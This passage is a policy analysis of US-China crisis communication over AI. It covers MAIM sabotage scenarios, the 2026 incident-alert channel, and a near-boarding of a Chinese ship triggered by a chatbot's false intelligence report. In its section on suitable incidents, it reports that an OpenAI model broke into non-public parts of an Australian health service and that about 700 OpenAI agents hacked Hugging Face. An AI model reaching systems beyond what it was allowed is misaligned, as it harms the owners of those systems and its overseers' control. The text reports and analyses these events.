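On the first morning, the company or military unit that runs the site has to explain the loss. Its managers would rather report a foreign attack than their own mistake, and recent purges have given officials more reason to fear blame. They may also be right that it was an attack. Beijing published its version of past accidents in less than a day, and engineers probably could not reliably rule out sabotage in that time. MAIM depends on an accurate diagnosis, but Beijing's past behavior suggests that it would settle on an explanation within hours without one.

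Whether Beijing makes an accusation depends partly on who knows about the failure. The world saw the ruined embassy in 1999, but few outsiders may notice that a data center has stopped working. An accusation would reveal the project and its weakness. Beijing might investigate in secret and go public months later, at a time that suited it. In the meantime, Washington would have no way of knowing that Chinese leaders were angry or considering a response.

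By the second day, American officials may have heard of the failure and want to call. If the United States had nothing to do with it, they would deny involvement, but a guilty government would do the same. Because Washington had threatened sabotage in advance, its denial would be even harder to prove than its explanation of the Belgrade bombing. If the United States was responsible, it would have to admit this privately to explain what it wanted, and trust Beijing not to publish the admission.

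The prediction that Beijing would go silent is the least certain in the table. If Chinese leaders thought more sabotage was coming, they might take a call from Washington for reassurance, as they did in 2020. If they had already decided to punish Washington, as in 2022, the negotiation MAIM depends on would probably not begin.

On the third day, judging by its known habits, Beijing would probably cancel meetings or limit mineral exports, which would leave time for a settlement. But outsiders know too little about its secret responses to rule out a retaliatory cyberattack. If the failure was really an accident, Americans would see such an attack as unprovoked. They might then escalate, while Beijing believed Washington had already done so.

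MAIM departs most from China's past behavior in requiring Beijing to pause a sabotaged project, or at least to discuss inspections. Chinese leaders would more likely order the engineers to restore the latest saved version and guard the building better. They would see this as an ordinary repair after a suspicious failure, but by Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, Washington could take it as evidence of belligerence and move on to more severe sabotage.

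## Would an emergency channel for AI incidents work?

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Ten weeks later they had not said who would run it or which incidents it would cover. If they build it, it will probably help most when an AI system endangers both countries and neither has accused the other yet. The channel will probably be least useful after a clash between their forces, because Beijing has often refused to talk at such times. Good design could not make Chinese leaders answer, but it could shorten delays and make silence easier to interpret.

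### How the two governments reached the agreement

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles China's economic policy, in New York on September 20. Bessent then told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). He did not explain how the system would work. Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

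On September 24, a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm Bessent's statement that the channel had been agreed. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had already published information about the trade talks and referred the reporter to the responsible department, without naming it. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, published the exchange. Two days later, Beijing announced the agreement. Guo may not have known about it, or Beijing may have wanted to save the news for the two presidents. Either way, his evasion was a poor guide to what China would do next.

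American specialists could not foresee the agreement either. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, Washington time, the White House announced one in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published Beijing's version on September 26 in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI as the seventh item.

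The two versions agree on the main points: a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. The White House wrote that the countries had established the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese text says they agree to establish it and will meet "in" November. The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence".

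The difference in names could cause trouble. The Trump administration uses "SI" to mean all AI. A Chinese official who read "SI incident" in the researchers' narrower sense might think an ordinary chatbot's error did not qualify. Ambiguity helped in the EP-3 letter of 2001, but the staff on both sides of an emergency channel need to know in advance that they mean the same thing by the term.

Bessent's description of the incidents has also shifted. In September he described them as threats to national security, a limit that appears in neither summit text. On November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said the channel was for "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he meant incidents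 involving a country's own models. It is unclear who would then have to report an incident in which criminals in a third country use a Chinese model that anyone can download.

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue mentions neither topic. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that Bessent also did not offer to slow AI development.

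Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him first describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as a ban on launching "major" military operations without a human. The second version is much narrower, because most encounters between American and Chinese forces are minor. Still, either version goes further than the commitment Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

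### What exists so far

| Question | What the two governments have announced by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which agencies run the channel? | None named |
| Who may send a warning? | Either government, with no office or rank specified |
| What should they report? | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing specified |
| Is it operating? | No announcement |
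| Did the November dialogue take place? | No announcement |

The dialogue still had no date on November 17. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation about military AI as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met quietly. On November 23 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a discussion called *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), which suggests outside experts still considered the matter open. A late meeting would mean little by itself, since the two militaries have not signed their crisis memorandum either.

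The two officials who negotiated the channel both work on the economy, and Guo treated it as a matter for the trade talks. If economic officials also run it, the channel may stay open during some disputes that would close a military one. In 2026 the trade negotiators kept meeting despite new chip rules and accusations of model theft. But they don't always respond promptly. According to the US trade representative, the Chinese side put off an American call in October 2025.

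### The ship that US forces nearly boarded

The United States and China came close to an AI incident before they had an emergency channel for one. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN broke the story on September 18, citing four anonymous people, and Schuler (2026) summarizes it in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

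An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military and looked like any other. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

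Even if the AI incident channel had already existed, it would have been useless while the report was circulating, because nobody knew there was an incident.

Once the aircraft were in the air, American officers could have asked Beijing about the cargo. But they thought they were intercepting nuclear weapons parts, and asking would have given the crew time to hide or dump them. They also had little reason to trust the reply. In 1993 Washington accepted Beijing's word about the *Yinhe*, another Chinese cargo ship, only after inspectors had searched it. Even if the officers had wanted to ask, a question about cargo belongs on an ordinary diplomatic or military line.

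The channel would have been most useful if the officials had found the error an hour later, when armed Americans were already on the ship. Washington would then have known, while Beijing could not, that a chatbot's mistake had led to the boarding, not a decision to confront China. An immediate message might have reached Chinese leaders before they published their own explanation, which took them less than a day in past accidents.

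Beijing might not have believed that a chatbot's error was to blame. That explanation would have sounded no better than the outdated maps that Washington blamed for the Belgrade bombing. The best proof would have been the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, but sharing it would have revealed American spying on the ship's documents. The Chinese crew and public would also have seen the event as an armed boarding, not an AI incident. Beijing might have responded by cutting off military talks and ignoring a message about software on a civilian channel.

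Washington could also have used the channel afterward to report the near miss and build confidence, but that seems very unlikely. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions even months later, and governments seldom tell a rival about an embarrassing error they have kept from their own public.

A second look at the evidence prevented the boarding. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, drew the lesson that intelligence officers have to keep checking AI output against several sources. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no common standard for doing so.

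The episode is also a problem for the human-control agreement. Humans were involved at every step, from asking the question to circulating the report and ordering the aircraft to take off, so the operation would have satisfied even the broader of Bessent's two versions. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, writes in the same collection as Xiao that the human role in many such systems amounts to formal approval with little real chance to intervene. But humans also stopped the boarding, and a rule that keeps people involved at least gives someone the chance to have doubts.

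CNN's story appeared two days before Bessent announced his proposal. Neither government has linked the two, and the idea of a dialogue was already months old. Scholars have made the link, including Shen Yi of Fudan University, who told Feng that the near-boarding made US–China cooperation on AI safety a practical necessity for managing crises. Feng's article ran in the state-run *Global Times*, so Beijing evidently did not object to the argument, but that does not make it official policy.

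### Incidents that would suit the channel better

Two accidents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, are closer to what the channel's designers have in mind. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model accessed individual records. In July, a group of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

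Suppose the first of these had happened to a Chinese ministry. Chinese security officers, who already accuse the National Security Agency of breaking into Chinese systems, would have found an intruder coming from American computers. With a quick message, American officials could have told them which company's model it was, when it got in and how to recognize its activity. The Chinese could have checked much of this against their own records. In this respect the case is easier than Belgrade, where they had no independent way to test the American story.

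For that to work, OpenAI would have to notice the accident and tell the US government, which would then have to tell China. The two governments have announced no role for companies, and Lim and Kok say private-sector involvement is missing from the plan. Any delay in a company's report would delay the warning, and a Chinese company whose model had broken into an American network might well tell its regulator late or not at all.

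### Getting a warning through

Several proposals aim to speed up the exchange. The simplest is to send written messages instead of calling. Writing gives officials time to consult each other, and Freeman and McFarland, citing Ruhl, add that a text-only line is easier to protect against damage during a conflict.

Text can also follow a fixed form, with blanks for the time, the system involved, the networks affected and what the sender has done to stop it. That would prevent omissions like those Tokyo complained about in the Chinese radio message of December 2025. Forgery is a newer concern. A Chinese officer who could not be sure that the American voice on the line was real would have good reason to wait. In an essay published alongside Xiao's, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, says the two countries should agree on ways to verify text and voice messages and promise not to use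 AI to imitate each other's officials.

Ruhl also suggested letting the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. This fits what is known about the Defense Telephone Link, where Chinese staff picked up but could not discuss anything sensitive. They would only have to confirm receipt, which their leaders could authorize ahead of time. Confirmation alone would be of little use, as the 2016 drone dispute showed.

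Its main value might lie in making silence more informative. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a Chinese duty officer acknowledges 98 percent of messages on ordinary days, but only half of them once leaders have ordered silence. Suppose also that American officials see a 10 percent chance of such an order. In 1,000 cases, leaders would have ordered silence in 100, and 50 of those messages would go unacknowledged. So would 18 of the other 900. The chance that a missing acknowledgment reflects an order is therefore:

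50 ÷ (50 + 18) ≈ 0.74

A missing acknowledgment would raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 74 percent. It would not show why the order was given, though punishment is a more likely reason than preparation for an attack. But Washington would learn within minutes that it should try another route.

That only works if acknowledgments are routine, so the two sides would have to exchange messages all the time. Judging by the defense link, test messages are weak practice. Real notices about small matters would be better, because staff would have to find the right engineer, get approval and send something that might be slightly embarrassing. Advance notice of large AI-enabled exercises, which Kahl proposes, would be a natural place to start, since Beijing has already given notice of a missile launch. Reporting a minor software fault would be harder, because someone would have to admit the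 fault.

Technical staff at both ends could make such messages more useful. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and Shen says that neither country need share its core algorithms or military models. Sun Chenghao wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a real malfunction from a deliberate attack. If engineers could do that reliably, they would solve the problem that did the most harm in 1999 and 2001. For now, they can probably compare server addresses, times and copies of malicious code, which may show what happened but will rarely prove that it was unintentional.

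Chinese engineers, like Chinese diplomats and officers, would risk being accused of being under foreign influence. They would need written permission, given before any emergency, to send a specified list of facts. Without it, they would wait for the leadership as everyone else does, and the delay would be the same even though the people waiting were better informed.

### Agreeing on what counts

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared understanding of when an incident deserves a warning or how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes, he worries that one of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao and Kahl both want the countries to agree on categories of incident. The 2023 balloon dispute supports their view, because the two governments apparently disagreed about whether the defense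 link was meant for such incidents.

Officials must be able to use the categories in the first hour. Kahl suggests defining four kinds of dangerous military action, by whether they disrupt or destroy something and whether they are intentional or accidental. These definitions would be useful in a later investigation, but nobody knows the intent at the start. A Chinese officer who had to choose between "intentional" and "accidental" before sending a message would be either accusing or absolving the United States. Categories based on visible effects would avoid this, because an official who doesn't know who sent an AI system into a network can still report that it is active there without permission.

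Melanie Sisson of Brookings, whose paper Kahl and Sun Chenghao are discussing, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The near-boarding was about to enter the action phase when officials stopped it. Most proposed channels are for the effect phase, when damage is already visible. Adding a category for errors that a government catches in its own systems would cover the earlier phases, but each government would have to trust the other not to publicize the errors it reported.

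Precise categories give a reluctant government grounds for saying that an event does not qualify. If the list covers only civilian systems, Beijing could decline to discuss a military drone. A short list with a final entry for anything else that either side considers urgent would make such a refusal harder to justify, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

### Keeping the channel open

An emergency channel won't help if Beijing closes it. In August 2022 Beijing suspended talks with Washington on climate change and drugs as well as military ones, so it might also suspend an AI channel limited to civilian subjects. The two governments could promise never to suspend the channel, but that promise would be hard to enforce.

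Freeman and McFarland recommend forms of contact that Beijing would have little reason to cancel. One is low-profile meetings between designated officials, modeled on the ambassadors' talks that began in 1955. They write that those talks may have been little more than organized shouting matches, but people credit them with lowering the risk of war at several decisive moments. Suspending a channel that few people have heard of is a poor way to punish the other side, because it sends no public message. The AI channel has lost that advantage because both presidents announced it, though its daily work could still be obscure.

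They also propose a nonpartisan coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when presidents change and get to know Chinese officials. This would deal with turnover in Washington but do less about turnover in Beijing, where several officers Americans had learned to call have lost their posts. The two sides would also have to settle the coordinator's rank, or they could repeat the 2021 argument over which Chinese general was the right counterpart for the American defense secretary.

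Unofficial dialogues are the backup with the best record. They helped bring about General Milley's reassuring call in 2020, and similar forums now exist for AI. Brookings and a Tsinghua University center have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, and retired generals and admirals from both countries meet in another. Freeman and McFarland warn that Washington has been weakening these dialogues by hollowing out the institutions that supported them. Both used to work at one of those institutions, the US Institute of Peace, so they have a personal interest, but the 2020 case supports their concern.

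The drawback is that such talks are slow. The fear that participants passed on in 2020 was about something that might happen over the following weeks. Retired officers and professors could not have sorted out a spreading AI attack in an afternoon, and they have no authority to say what either government will do. They could usefully tell each government that the other was frightened, or that an unanswered message had arrived.

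### Who expects it to work?

Sun Chenghao makes the best argument for optimism. He told Lim and Kok that the proposed mechanism requires the two countries only to recognize that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. It could become their first arrangement specifically for AI crises and help them establish facts and intentions early. His argument fits Milley's call, which Beijing welcomed out of fear. Sun Chenghao is more guarded in the collection with Xiao, where he writes that even the best technical categories will not bring stability without political trust. Both statements can be true if the channel needs little trust to open but much more to survive a serious dispute.

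The shared fear may be weaker in Washington than in Beijing. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. American officials usually complain that Beijing will not answer the phone, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the White House would take a warning about runaway AI seriously.

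Others put their hopes in the two leaders. Bessent calls their meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The list runs from Beijing in May to Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with Miami to follow. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Wu that the summit's attention to working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make the calmer relationship last. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consulting firm, considered the New York talks a success simply because both sides had agreed to continue. He expects substance only after they build trust.

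Xi's personal support could matter a lot because Chinese officials wait for his approval. If he told an agency to answer American warnings at once, its staff would have permission to respond, which officials on the defense link lack. But his support also makes the channel depend on his relations with Trump. Even on paper, the channel has existed only during a friendly period, and the hotlines also seemed to work in such periods.

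Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a university institute in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set up the channel as a confidence-building measure, but he doubts they will use it effectively. He expects companies on both sides to keep competing as hard as before. Freeman and McFarland wrote in January, before the two governments had agreed to anything on AI, but their argument also applies to this channel. They think Beijing values negotiating such links as a way to improve relations, and that Washington should not mistake this for a wish to talk quickly in a crisis. Since September there have been two announcements and a presidential meeting but no public sign of a working channel, which fits their view so far. The channel may also just need more time, since the Defense Telephone Link took years to negotiate.

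Bessent himself has given Beijing reasons for caution. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. After Shenzhen he said that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. A Chinese official who received an American warning about an AI accident would have to consider whether Washington was trying to help or to find out how advanced China's AI was. An American official would have the same doubt about a Chinese message.

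The easiest warnings to believe would therefore be about dangers that give the sender no advantage, such as a criminal group using a stolen model against banks in both countries. Trump and Xi could name the offices that would send and receive such warnings at their meeting planned for mid-December in Miami.
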